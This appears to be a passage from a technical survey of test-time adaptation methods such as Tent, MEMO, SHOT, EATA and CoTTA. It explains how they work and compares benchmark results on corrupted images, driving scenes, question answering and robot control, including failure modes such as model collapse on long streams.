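A classifier of cats and dogs predicts "dog" when d, the dog score minus the cat score, is positive. Suppose that in fog four dogs have d = 3, three cats have d = −1.5, and a fourth cat has d = 0.2, so it is misclassified as a dog. The only adjustable weight is a number b, added to every d. Each image contributes p(1 − p)d to the change in b, where p is the probability of "dog". The four dogs together contribute +0.54, the three correctly classified cats −0.67, and the misclassified cat +0.05. The total is −0.08, so b falls until it reaches about −0.5. Along the way, the fourth cat becomes correctly classified,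 although its own gradient had been pushing b up.

The dogs have little influence on the shared weight because the model's predictions for them are already confident. The cats are closer to the decision boundary, and most are on the correct side, so the weight moves in the direction that helps classify cats correctly.

Training a model on its own predictions works if images of the same class form a cluster and few images lie between clusters. Moving the decision boundary away from most of the data then tends to place it in a gap between classes. *MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) uses this assumption, which comes from earlier work on learning from partly labelled data, to justify training the model to be confident. The method also requires most of each cluster to start on the correct side of the boundary.

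Wang and colleagues found signs that Tent does more than undo the corruption. On CIFAR-100-C with Gaussian noise, recomputing the statistics moved the network's features back towards those of clean images. Tent moved them further from the clean features, but closer to those of a network adapted with the true labels. The benefit also carried over to images that Tent had not adapted to.

Entropy is still a strong loss on some standard benchmarks. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026), Tent, which minimizes entropy, had the largest average gain of three methods on CIFAR-10-C, and its advantage was biggest under the worst corruptions.

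### When the clusters are in the wrong place

Suppose thicker fog adds another 2 to every d in the example. The cats now have d = 0.5 or 2.2 and the dogs have d = 5, so the model classifies them all as dogs. A boundary at 3 or 4 would still separate the cats from the dogs, but every image now pushes b upwards, away from that solution.

*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) reports both outcomes for a ResNet-50 trained to find tumours in tissue images from one hospital. At a second hospital, where 49.8% of the images were normal, the model called 62.8% normal before entropy minimisation and 52.4% afterwards, so its predictions became better balanced. At a third hospital, where 49.6% were normal, the share it called normal rose from 85.0% to 100.0%, so it no longer reported any tumours. On ImageNet-C at the strongest fog level, where 0.2% of the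 images were of geysers, an ImageNet model called 25.5% "geyser" before adaptation and 99.3% afterwards.

Nielen and colleagues attribute these failures to clusters that the shift has merged or pushed across the decision boundary. Entropy minimisation then tightens the merged cluster. Training only γ and β leaves the final classifier unchanged, so the boundary can't move to match the shifted clusters. Their examples suggest that a strong initial bias towards some classes is a warning sign, but don't establish how much bias is too much.

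Tent can also fail when the source model is wrong about most inputs. Wang and colleagues used it to adapt a network trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, and the error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%. A network trained on house numbers started with an error of only 18.2% on handwritten digits, and one pass of Tent reduced it to 10.0%.

Accuracy can vary widely between runs that reach similarly low entropy on the same data. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran DeYO, an entropy-based method, five times on zoom-blurred images at severity 5, one image at a time, changing only the random seed. Final entropy was between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy had an accuracy of 34.6%.

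A model can lower the entropy of its predictions without making them more accurate. For example, doubling the class scores 2, 1 and 0 reduces entropy from 0.83 to 0.44 but leaves the predicted class the same. In *ZeroSiam*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) found that the scores grew rapidly in size when Tent adapted a ResNet-50 to snowy ImageNet-C images. A common pattern also increasingly dominated the predictions.

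### Agreement across altered copies

MEMO adapts to a single image at a time. It makes several randomly altered copies, averages the model's predicted probabilities over them to get p̄, and takes one gradient step on

L = H(p̄)

It then classifies the original image with the updated weights and starts again from the source model for the next image. Unlike Tent, it updates the weights before it predicts.

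The entropy of the average prediction differs from the average of the entropies. Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on one copy and 0.1 on another. Each prediction is fairly confident, with an entropy of 0.33. But the average is 0.5 for each class, which has the highest possible entropy, 0.69. MEMO's loss is low only if the predictions are confident and agree.

Most of MEMO's benefit seems to come from making the model's predictions more confident. Zhang and colleagues tested a small vision transformer designed for robustness on ImageNet-R, a set of artworks and other renditions of ImageNet classes. The error was 52.3% without adaptation and 49.0% when they averaged the predictions over the copies without updating any weights. It fell to 44.2% when they minimised the average entropy of the separate predictions, and to 43.8% with MEMO.

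MEMO restarts from the original weights for each image, which keeps it from learning to give every image the same label with full confidence. A model that did this would have a loss of zero, and MEMO tended towards such solutions in preliminary experiments where Zhang and colleagues let the updates accumulate.

### Rewarding varied predictions

Tent's loss has the same degenerate minimum. SHOT, the method of Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, adds a term that makes it less attractive. SHOT makes many passes over a complete set of new images, so it isn't a method for streams, but its loss can be applied to a batch:

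L = (1/n) Σ_i H(p(x_i)) − H(p̂)

Here p̂ is the average of the predicted probabilities over all n images. The first term is small when each prediction is confident, and the second lowers the loss when the predictions as a group cover many classes. With two classes, cat and dog, confidently calling every image a cat gives L = 0 − 0 = 0. Giving both classes equal probability on every image gives 0.69 − 0.69 = 0. Confidently calling half the images cats and half dogs gives 0 − 0.69 = −0.69, the lowest possible value.

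The extra term raised accuracy considerably. On Office-Home, which has 65 kinds of everyday object in four visual styles, a ResNet-50 was 60.2% accurate without adaptation, 55.5% with entropy alone and 70.5% with both terms. On VisDA-C, where a ResNet-101 trained on computer-rendered objects has to classify real ones, the figures were 46.6%, 63.3% and 80.4%.

SHOT also uses pseudo-labels, but takes them from clusters. It calculates a centre for each class by averaging image features, weighted by the predicted probabilities, and gives each image the label of the nearest centre. On Office-Home, training on these labels alone gave 68.9% accuracy, compared with 64.1% for ordinary pseudo-labels.

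The diversity term is harmful when the true classes are unbalanced. In a batch of 90 cars and 10 birds, classifying all 100 correctly and confidently gives L = −0.33. Classifying 40 of the cars as birds, just as confidently, lowers the loss to −0.69, even though the answer is worse. Video from a motorway would constantly produce unbalanced batches like this. Liang and colleagues dropped the term when they adapted a 65-class model to data containing only 25 of the classes.

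Nielen and colleagues use a milder correction, dividing each image's entropy by a running estimate of how often the model predicts the class it assigned to that image. This stops common predictions from dominating the gradient without directly rewarding an even split across classes. But it gives every predicted class equal weight, so a mistaken prediction of a rare class has a large influence.

### Which weights to update

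The choice of which weights to update limits what adaptation can correct and what it can break. Tent's γ and β make up less than 1% of a typical network's parameters. They can scale or shift a channel's values, which is useful if noise activates some channels everywhere, but they can't combine channels in a new way to detect a pattern that the source model has no channel for. They can still do serious damage. If γ = 0 throughout a layer, the layer's output is the same for every image.

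Updating the whole network allows much larger corrections, including new visual features, but it can also lower entropy in ways unrelated to the images, such as raising the final score of one class. Wang and colleagues found that updating all the weights never improved on the source model, and that updating only the last layer helped at first but then reduced accuracy. Zhang and colleagues got mixed results with their robust transformer.

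| Weights updated by Tent | ImageNet-C, mean corruption error | ImageNet-R, error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 52.3% |
| γ and β | 46.8% | 50.7% |
| All | 44.7% | 74.1% |

Updating all of the model's parameters worked best on one dataset and very badly on the other. Without labels, an operator would have had no direct way to tell whether the updates were helping or hurting.

SHOT freezes the final classifier and updates all the layers before it. The fixed classifier preserves the meaning of each class, and the features can change to fit it. Wang and colleagues tried this with Tent on VisDA-C, where a ResNet-50's error was 56.1% without adaptation, 45.6% after they updated γ and β, and 39.6% after they updated everything except the classifier. Updating more weights may therefore be worthwhile when the shift is large.

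The loss also limits which weights a method can update. Xiao and Snoek point out that methods with a side task update only the layers that both tasks share, whereas methods with a loss on the predictions can update every weight.

Adapters are small trainable modules added to a frozen network. In Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Golden Subspace*, the adapter changes a list of features f just before the classifier:

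f′ = f + V(s ⊙ Vᵀf)

The columns of V are 64 directions in feature space, s contains one learned number for each direction, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. When s = 0, the adapter leaves the features unchanged. The adapter can strengthen or weaken the directions that most affect the class scores, but it can't recover details that earlier layers have lost. Lai and colleagues chose such a narrow module because updating more weights takes more computation and makes the model more likely to drift when pseudo-labels are noisy.

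Prompts change the network's input without changing its weights. Maharana and colleagues include visual prompts, which are learned additions to the input, among the main approaches to continual adaptation. A visual prompt can compensate for some changes in appearance, but only through features that the frozen network can already compute. CLIP also allows text prompts, and its class descriptions, such as "a photo of a dog", determine the class boundaries. A learned text prompt can therefore move the boundaries but can't repair image features that fog has distorted.

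A bad adapter or prompt can spoil every prediction while it is in place, but removing it restores the source model exactly. If the system changes γ and β instead, it can restore the source model from a copy of their original values, which takes little space. Restoring a fully updated network requires a second copy of all its weights. Updates can take a lot of computation even when few weights are trainable, because gradients for early layers must pass back through the frozen layers above them.

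## How much accuracy does adaptation gain, and where does it do harm?

Adaptation raises accuracy most when images are badly corrupted and can lower it when they are nearly clean. The August 2026 study *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* measures this pattern in the most detail, covering every combination of corruption type and severity in CIFAR-10-C.

### Seventy-five conditions on CIFAR-10-C

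The researchers compared an unadapted WideResNet-28-10 classifier with three adaptation methods: recomputed normalisation statistics, Tent, and EATA, a variant of Tent that skips some images and penalises changes to important weights. Each of the 75 conditions had 10,000 images in batches of 200. They restored the source model before every condition, so the results cover adaptation to one condition at a time.

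| Severity | Unadapted accuracy | Recomputed statistics | Tent | EATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% | 90.4% |
| 2 | 81.3% | 88.3% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% | 87.6% | 86.6% |
| 4 | 67.6% | 83.4% | 84.8% | 83.5% |
| 5 | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% | 79.7% |

On average, recomputing the statistics added 12.17 points of accuracy, EATA added 12.25 and Tent added 13.29. Recomputing the statistics gave about 92% of Tent's gain without training any weights. Tent had the highest average at every severity, but the 95% confidence interval for its gain, 10.28 to 16.29 points, overlaps with the intervals for the other two methods, so the researchers do not treat the ranking as settled.

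Tent gained 28.0 points on noise, 15.4 on blur, 8.4 on digital corruptions and only 5.1 on weather, even though fog and snow are common examples of why a model should adapt. The unadapted model was already fairly accurate on most of the weather corruptions, so there was less accuracy to recover. The largest gain came where the unadapted model was least accurate. Under impulse noise at severity 5, accuracy was 27.1% without adaptation, 63.7% with recomputed statistics and 67.0% with Tent.

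Tent did worse than the unadapted model in 6 of the 75 conditions: brightness at severities 1 to 3, and fog, contrast and defocus blur at severity 1. The other two methods did worse in those six and in fog at severity 2. In all these conditions the unadapted model was already at least 90% accurate. Its stored statistics still suited the images, so replacing them with estimates from 200 images mostly added error. Tent also trained the model, which usually reduced accuracy slightly more. At brightness severity 1, Tent lost 1.14 points, compared with 0.79 for recomputed statistics alone.

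These losses are small compared with the gains. Suppose a camera's images are either slightly too bright, where Tent loses 1.14 points of accuracy, or corrupted at severity 5, where it gains 24.9 points on average. If Tent restarts whenever the condition changes, it raises overall accuracy once more than about 4% of the images are severely corrupted.

EATA's results were almost identical to those of recomputed statistics, with an average difference of 0.09 points. The researchers attribute this to EATA's filters, and the likely cause is the threshold on one of them. That filter skips an image if the cosine similarity between its predicted probabilities and the running average of earlier predictions exceeds 0.05. If the average is spread evenly over C classes, the similarity is always at least 1/√C. With ten classes this minimum is 0.32, so the filter probably discarded nearly every image.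 With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, for which Press and colleagues used the same threshold, the minimum is 0.03 and confident predictions can pass. The CIFAR-10-C results are therefore weak evidence of how well EATA works with suitable settings.

### What changes when adaptation carries forward

Tent does better when the source model is restored before each condition. At severity 5, the study's figures match earlier figures from Wang and colleagues, in which Tent's error was 18.6% with restarts and 20.7% without them. Recomputing statistics alone gave an error of 20.4%, so training on entropy brought no further gain without restarts.

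The 2026 study also included a stream without restarts, and Tent did better on it. This stream cycled through six corruptions in 256 batches, while the standard stream has 750 batches of the same size. Tent's accuracy on Gaussian noise was 74.4% the first time and 76.4% when the noise returned, while recomputed statistics gave 72.5% both times. The difference from the earlier result may be because this stream was shorter and had fewer corruptions.

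More elaborate methods keep their advantage throughout the standard stream. *Robust Mean Teacher for Continual and Gradual Test-Time Adaptation* (2022) introduced RMT, which trains the model to match the predictions of a slowly changing copy of itself, and compared it with CoTTA, which also uses such a copy. The errors below are for 15 corruptions in turn at severity 5, without resets.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, WideResNet-28 | CIFAR-100-C, ResNeXt-29 |
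|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 43.5% | 46.4% |
| Recomputed statistics | 20.4% | 35.4% |
| Tent | 20.7% | 60.9% |
| CoTTA | 16.2% | 32.5% |
| RMT | 14.5% | 29.0% |
| RMT with stored training images | 13.9% | 27.6% |

Recomputed statistics again account for most of the improvement, including about 80% of RMT's gain on CIFAR-10-C and 63% on CIFAR-100-C. Tent's error on CIFAR-100-C rose steadily from 37.2% on the first corruption, where recomputed statistics gave 42.1%, to 90.4% on the last. Its average error does not show this decline.

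Even the version of RMT that stores no training images needs them before deployment. The developer uses them to calculate an average feature vector for each class and to run a warm-up on 50,000 images. Without the warm-up, RMT's error on CIFAR-10-C was 16.7%, slightly higher than CoTTA's, so RMT's lead on that benchmark depends on data that CoTTA does not need.

The ranking also depends on how abruptly conditions change. The RMT team ran ImageNet-C as a gradual stream, with the severity of each corruption rising and falling. At severity 5, CoTTA's error was 43.1% and Tent's was 58.9%, whereas on the abrupt stream the two errors were almost equal, at 62.7% and 62.6%. By the time the gradual stream reaches severity 5, though, the model has already adapted to four milder levels of the same corruption, so it has also had more data to adapt on.

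### Conflicting figures for ImageNet-C

Published error rates for the same methods on ImageNet-C differ by several points, and in one case by more than 20. The figures below are for a ResNet-50 at severity 5. Press and colleagues reported accuracies, which are converted here to error rates. The last column comes from the July 2026 survey by Maharana and colleagues.

| Method | Wang and colleagues | RMT team | Press and colleagues | Maharana and colleagues |
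|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 82.4% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Recomputed statistics | 72.1% | 68.6% | 68.5% | 65.2% |
| Tent | 66.5% | 62.6% | 84.4% | 62.5% |
| CoTTA | 63.0% | 62.7% | 66.0% | 56.2% |
| RMT | – | 59.8% | – | 54.8% |

The length of the stream may explain much of the disagreement about Tent. Press and colleagues used all 750,000 images. If the other studies used the common shorter version, with 5,000 images per corruption, errors had less time to build up. CoTTA's settings also differ between papers. At each step, CoTTA resets a random share of weights to their source values. Wang and colleagues give this share as 1%, and Press and colleagues as 0.1%.

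The differences in the second row must come from the batch size, the selection of images or the exact source model. The length of the stream and the order of the corruptions cannot explain them, because the statistics are recomputed from each batch alone.

The survey's figure of 56.2% for CoTTA is harder to explain. Maharana and colleagues state that they took their results from the original publications or from two benchmark studies, one of which is the RMT paper. But CoTTA's original paper gives 63.0% and the RMT paper gives 62.7%. The survey's 54.8% for RMT is also better than the RMT team's best result of 56.4%, which required stored training images and four updates per batch.

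On CIFAR-100-C, the survey lists an error of 34.2% for Tent, but both earlier papers give 60.9% with the same network. The lower figure makes Tent look slightly better than recomputed statistics and does not show its decline. The survey's 28.9% for RoTTA on CIFAR-100-C also needs checking. Its CIFAR-10-C figures for Tent, CoTTA and RMT match the earlier papers, but its other two classification tables are not a sound basis for ranking methods.

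Accuracy is still low even in the better-supported results. In experiments by Press and colleagues, CoTTA reached 34.0% accuracy, which is nearly double the unadapted model's 18.0% but only 2.5 percentage points higher than the accuracy of a model with recomputed statistics.

### Natural shifts and driving scenes

Artificial corruptions are applied to the same photographs as the clean test set, so the objects, viewpoints and class proportions stay the same, whereas natural shifts can change all of these. *AR-TTA* (2023) tested streams with natural shifts, including one from SHIFT, a collection of simulated driving scenes. Recomputing the statistics lowered accuracy by about 8 to 10 points compared with the frozen model, and leading adaptation methods also did worse than the frozen model. The paper's own method did better, but it used stored training images and statistics calculated in advance.

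Problems also appeared on driving images when Wang and colleagues adapted SegFormer-B5. They tested the model, which was trained on Cityscapes street scenes, on photographs from the ACDC dataset that cycled ten times through fog, night, rain and snow. The score, mean intersection over union, is the number of pixels where the predicted and true areas of a class overlap, divided by the number that either area covers, then averaged over the classes.

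CoTTA scored 58.6, compared with 56.7 for the unadapted model, 52.3 for Tent and 52.0 for recomputed statistics. Tent matched the unadapted model in the first cycle but averaged 47.8 in the tenth, while CoTTA's score hardly changed between cycles. CoTTA's advantage over the unadapted model was about 3 points in rain and less than 1 at night, when the unadapted model was weakest. On CIFAR-10-C, by contrast, the hardest conditions gave the largest gains.

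SegFormer mostly uses layer normalisation, but Wang and colleagues point out that it has one batch normalisation layer. Recomputing batch statistics can therefore change its results. The system processed one image at a time, so the layer's new statistics came from a single street scene. The survey by Maharana and colleagues reports different scores for this benchmark, but recomputed statistics and Tent also score below the unadapted model there.

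Other natural shifts are less of a problem. The RMT team tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R, which contains artworks and other renditions, and on DomainNet-126, where the images change between photographs, clip art, paintings and sketches. Every method beat the unadapted model on both datasets. On DomainNet-126, the average error was 45.3% without adaptation, 41.9% with recomputed statistics, 40.3% with Tent and 34.7% with RMT.

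### Favourable batches

The results on DomainNet-126 depend heavily on batch size. Recomputing statistics from the 8 most recent images instead of a normal batch gave an error of 49.7%, worse than no adaptation. The error was 45.4% with 16 images, about the same as for the unadapted model, and 43.4% with 32.

Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, tested seven methods on the same benchmark with batches of 10. Their unadapted model had the same accuracy, 54.7%. Six of the methods did worse than that model even with the best settings, including Tent, which reached 52.2%. Only AdaContrast, which trains all the weights and compares features across altered copies of each image, did better, at 56.5%. On ImageNet-R, Tent still gained 2.8 points and EATA 6.9 with batches of 10.

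Larger batches do not always improve accuracy for methods that train. The researchers in the 2026 study varied the batch size on six corruptions at severities 3 and 5. Tent's average accuracy was 83.8% with batches of 32, 85.1% with 128 and 84.8% with 512. Accuracy with recomputed statistics rose at each step, from 82.3% to 83.6%. Larger batches give better statistics but fewer training steps for the same number of images. The researchers suggest that this trade-off explains Tent's results, but they did not test it separately.

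### Choosing settings without labels

Adaptation methods have settings, such as the learning rate, that developers must choose before deployment. Developers normally choose the values that give the highest accuracy on labelled examples, but a deployed model has no labelled examples of the new conditions. TTAB, a 2023 benchmark by Zhao, Liu, Alahi and Lin, compared methods using settings chosen with the test labels. Cygert and colleagues object that this shows only the best possible performance and favours methods with more settings to tune.

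They therefore measured accuracy when the choice relies on other information. They tried eight combinations of learning rate and momentum (which controls how much past updates influence the current one) for each method, and eight more for EATA and one other method. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at severity 5, where the unadapted model scored 18.0%.

| Basis for choosing the settings | Tent | EATA | MEMO |
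|---|---|---|---|
| All test labels | 31.4% | 36.0% | 25.0% |
| Labels for 100 test images | 30.3% | 32.3% | 23.6% |
| Accuracy on ordinary source images | 28.0% | 28.9% | 24.2% |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-100-C | 31.1% | 14.6% | 23.9% |
| Lowest entropy on the test stream | 1.5% | 2.0% | 22.6% |

Of Tent, EATA and MEMO, EATA did best when settings were chosen with full access to the labels, but it did worse than no adaptation when they were chosen on CIFAR-100-C. Choosing settings by low entropy worked very badly for both Tent and EATA, because it favours a model that gives every image the same label. MEMO was much less sensitive to the choice of settings because it restarts for every image, so the effects of a bad setting don't carry over to the next one. However, it was about ten times slower than the other methods.

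*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) recommends tuning on ImageNet-C corruptions kept out of the main test, then using the same settings on other datasets. Cygert and colleagues' results partly support this. Settings chosen on ImageNet-C gave Tent and EATA their best possible accuracy on ImageNet-R, and the source model was a ResNet-50 for both datasets. Settings chosen on CIFAR-100-C transferred badly, but they were chosen with a different network, a ResNeXt-29, as well as different images. Tuning on one shift may therefore be reasonable if the network stays the same.

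Good settings can also stop working as the stream gets longer. In tests by Cygert and colleagues, Tent's accuracy on a single pass through the CIFAR-100-C images was 60.2% with the best settings and 59.6% with those chosen on ImageNet-C. When they repeated the images ten times, the same two ways of choosing gave 60.4% and 28.7%, a problem that a short trial would not have revealed. The most practical remedy in their results is to label 100 images from the new conditions. This usually came within a point of the best possible accuracy, although EATA fell almost 4 points short on ImageNet-C.

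### Dependence on the source model

Adaptation looks more valuable when the source model is weak. On the 750,000-image stream, Press and colleagues found that EATA raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 18.0% to 41.8% and a vision transformer's from 40.1% to 44.4%. Replacing the ResNet-50 with the unadapted transformer would therefore have given nearly the same accuracy as adapting the ResNet-50, with no risk of error accumulation.

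*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* recommends testing adaptation on the most robust model available for the task. It also found that updating only the scale and shift parameters in batch normalisation layers works best for convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, while updating all the weights works best for vision transformers. A comparison that uses one architecture and one set of trainable weights can therefore favour a method for reasons unrelated to its loss.

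Some tables also mix source models. The survey names Continual-MAE the best method on CIFAR-10-C, with 12.6% error, but that result uses a vision transformer, while most of the others use a WideResNet-28. Continual-MAE's lead may come from the network rather than the adaptation.

### Text understanding

Most language models use layer normalisation, so any gain must come from training. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this case in *CTTA-T*. Their source model was XLM-RoBERTa-Base, a multilingual text model trained to answer questions about English passages. They tested it on questions with speech-recognition, typing or translation errors, on questions in Spanish, Chinese and Arabic, and on passages from other sources. The tasks arrived in streams of 7 or 11, with three orders for each length. A second version of the model had additional training for robustness.

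Their method, also called CTTA-T, trains a student model on the predictions of a slowly changing teacher. It runs the teacher several times with different parts switched off and discards examples on which these runs disagree. The teacher follows the student more closely when the text appears to have changed, and the method randomly resets some of the teacher's weights to their source values. The table gives the average percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

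| Method | XLM-RoBERTa-Base | Version trained for robustness |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 54.2% | 58.5% |
| Tent | 26.8% | 43.0% |
| CoTTA | 39.1% | 53.9% |
| SAR | 52.1% | 55.3% |
| CTTA-T without restoring weights | 47.6% | 55.7% |
| CTTA-T | 55.9% | 59.4% |

All six earlier methods in the comparison had lower averages than the unadapted model. The best of them was SAR, a more cautious version of Tent. CTTA-T beat the unadapted model in all six orders, by 1.6 points on the first version and 1.0 on the second. It also gained about 2.5 points on a separate stream of sentiment-analysis tasks. The other parts of CTTA-T reduced the damage from training, but without the step that restores source weights, it would still have done worse than no adaptation.

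The earlier *Robust Question Answering against Distribution Shifts with Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) reported strong improvements from adaptation, including from a teacher-student method called OIL. But on Liu and colleagues' streams, OIL averaged 38.7%, 15.5 points below the unadapted XLM-RoBERTa-Base. They argue that the earlier methods were designed for one fixed shift and accumulate errors when the tasks keep changing.

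### Robot policies

A walking robot faces similar changes when the ground becomes slippery or someone adds a load. Its policy, the network that chooses its movements, has no class probabilities to sharpen. Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, use a second network as a substitute for labels. This network, the critic, learns during training to estimate the future reward from an action, and developers often discard it afterwards. Alfarra and colleagues keep it, freeze its weights, and train the policy to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Their full method, TEMPO, minimises

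L = −(1/B) Σ_i [Q(o_i, a_i) + λ H(Z(o_i, a_i))]

where o_i is one of B stored observations, a_i is the action the policy would choose, and Q is the critic's estimate of the reward. The critic predicts a whole distribution Z of possible rewards, H is the entropy of that distribution, and λ is 0.5. Tent lowers entropy, but TEMPO raises it, because the critic can be overconfident in conditions it has never encountered. TEMPO also keeps a memory of the observations that the critic rates lowest, so that training concentrates on situations in which the robot is struggling. It updates the policy once every 128 steps.

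The researchers tested TEMPO on a simulated four-legged Go2 robot. With 5 kg on one calf, the robot's average score rose from 13.0 without adaptation to 16.0 with TEMPO. On rocky ground with height differences of 10 cm, it rose from 7.0 to 11.5. Across eight combinations of added weight and difficult ground, the average rose from 11.2 to 14.1. In another test, conditions became steadily harder and then returned to flat ground, where the adapted policy immediately performed as well as the original.

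They also attached weights of 3 kg and 2 kg to the left legs of a physical Go2, which adapted for four minutes using its own computer. They then tested it on five movement commands, with five three-second trials each, and scored how closely it followed the commanded velocity, out of a maximum of 150. The average score rose from 89.8 to 98.7, and every command improved, by 2.0 to 14.8 points.

The physical test covered one robot, one type of shift and a few minutes of adaptation. The source policy was also easy to improve, because the researchers had trained it only on flat ground and without the random variations in friction and weight that developers often add to make a policy robust. In simulation, however, TEMPO also improved a policy that had a built-in mechanism for adjusting to new conditions.

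## Do the gains last over a long deployment?

Most gains on corrupted images were measured on streams of at most 750,000 images, which a camera recording 30 frames per second produces in about seven hours. A method that never returns to the source weights has to keep its gains for as long as the model is in use.

### The CCC benchmark

Press and colleagues built CCC (Continually Changing Corruptions) to test whether the gains last. They objected that the older test stream, made by joining the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, was too short to reveal slow damage and switched abruptly between corruptions. Its difficulty also varied so much that a fall in accuracy could mean either a damaged model or harder images.

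Each CCC image has two ImageNet-C corruptions, one applied on top of the other, with severities from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25. To find out how hard each combination of corruptions and severities is, Press and colleagues applied it to 5,000 ImageNet photographs and measured the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50. In total, they evaluated more than 463 million corrupted images.

They used these measurements to plan gradual transitions. A transition from zoom blur to snow, for example, starts with zoom blur alone. Each step either weakens the blur by 0.25 or strengthens the snow by 0.25, until only snow remains. The program picks the path that keeps the unadapted model's average accuracy closest to a target. The images therefore stay about equally hard, so a lasting fall in an adapted model's accuracy suggests that adaptation has damaged it.

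The targets are about 34% for CCC-Easy, 17% for CCC-Medium and 2% for CCC-Hard. Each step lasts 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images, and the corruptions come in three random orders, which gives nine runs per difficulty level. On CCC-Hard, a full transition takes 41,000 images at the fastest speed and 205,000 at the slowest.

Every run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the joined ImageNet-C stream. With batches of 64, a model makes about 117,000 updates. The images are made from the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set, so each photograph appears about 150 times on average, with varying crops and corruptions.

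### Accuracy without resets

The table gives the average accuracy of a ResNet-50 in the experiments by Press and colleagues. ETA is EATA without the penalty for changing important weights.

| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Recomputed statistics | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
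| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |

Press and colleagues tested seven methods that train weights without full resets, and only EATA beat the unadapted model at all three CCC difficulty levels. On CCC-Easy, Tent scored 39 points lower than a method that only recomputes the normalisation statistics. Tent recomputes those statistics too, so the gap comes from training γ and β. CoTTA did badly even though it restores a small random share of its weights to their original values at every step.

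Recomputing the statistics alone beat every method except EATA. It also accounts for 8.5 of the 14.1 points that EATA gained on CCC-Easy.

EATA was less reliable with transformers than with convolutional networks. Press and colleagues tested it on nine architectures, and all six convolutional networks gained accuracy on both CCC-Medium and CCC-Hard. For the vision transformer ViT-B/16, accuracy fell from 42.0% to 38.5% on CCC-Medium and from 22.0% to 8.6% on CCC-Hard. The other two transformers, MaxViT and Swin, gained about 2 points on CCC-Medium but lost accuracy on CCC-Hard. ViT-B/16 uses layer normalisation, so it gains nothing from recomputed statistics to offset harmful training.

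### Newer methods on the same benchmark

Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, tested many more methods on CCC using one shared code base. Their method relies on resets, but most of the methods they compared it with do not. The table shows some of these methods, again with a ResNet-50.

| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
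| Unadapted | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| CoTTA | 17.5% | 9.8% | 1.5% |
| ETA | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| EATA | 49.5% | 39.2% | 0.8% |
| RoTTA | 2.3% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| PALM | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| PeTTA | 36.9% | 22.6% | 6.0% |
| SANTA | 47.7% | 34.5% | 9.5% |
| CMF | 49.3% | 40.6% | 0.9% |
| ROID | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |

PeTTA, SANTA and ROID beat the unadapted model at every difficulty level, and all three have a way to keep the model near its source state. ROID, for example, keeps mixing the source weights into the current ones. PeTTA still did worse than recomputed statistics had done in the earlier study. CMF, an extension of ROID, matched ROID on the two easier levels but collapsed on CCC-Hard. Newer methods were not always more stable. PALM, from 2025, did far worse than the unadapted model throughout.

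Lim and colleagues also tested ViT-B/16.

| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 54.9% | 41.7% | 14.8% |
| ETA | 45.1% | 33.7% | 1.2% |
| Continual-MAE | 51.2% | 43.5% | 26.9% |
| CMF | 61.5% | 51.5% | 1.8% |
| ROID | 60.9% | 52.2% | 14.3% |
| REM | 66.2% | 58.0% | 11.0% |

None of these methods beat the unadapted transformer at all three levels. REM had the largest gains on CCC-Easy and CCC-Medium but lost accuracy on CCC-Hard, while Continual-MAE gained most on CCC-Hard but lost accuracy on CCC-Easy. The unadapted transformer was more accurate at every level than any ResNet-50 in the previous table.

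Accuracy varied widely between the runs behind these averages. On CCC-Hard, ROID's accuracy with the transformer ranged from 1.0% to 25.8%. REM scored between 3.8% and 10.7% in eight runs and 38.5% in the ninth. On CCC-Medium, CMF scored at least 51.6% in eight runs but 34.2% in the ninth, well below the unadapted model. The runs differ only in the order of the corruptions and the speed of change. An operator cannot choose either, so the share of runs that fail may matter more to them than the average accuracy.

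### Conflicting results for EATA and ETA

EATA's accuracy on CCC-Hard was 8.7% in one study and 0.8% in the other, so the results conflict on whether EATA collapses. The table compares the studies and includes another test, in which Press and colleagues reduced EATA's penalty strength from 2,000 to 100.

| Method and study | Joined ImageNet-C | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
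| EATA, Press and colleagues, penalty 2,000 | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| EATA, Press and colleagues, penalty 100 | 46.7% | 47.7% | 36.5% | 3.8% |
| EATA, Lim and colleagues | 47.8% | 49.5% | 39.2% | 0.8% |
| ETA, Press and colleagues | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| ETA, Lim and colleagues | 43.6% | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |

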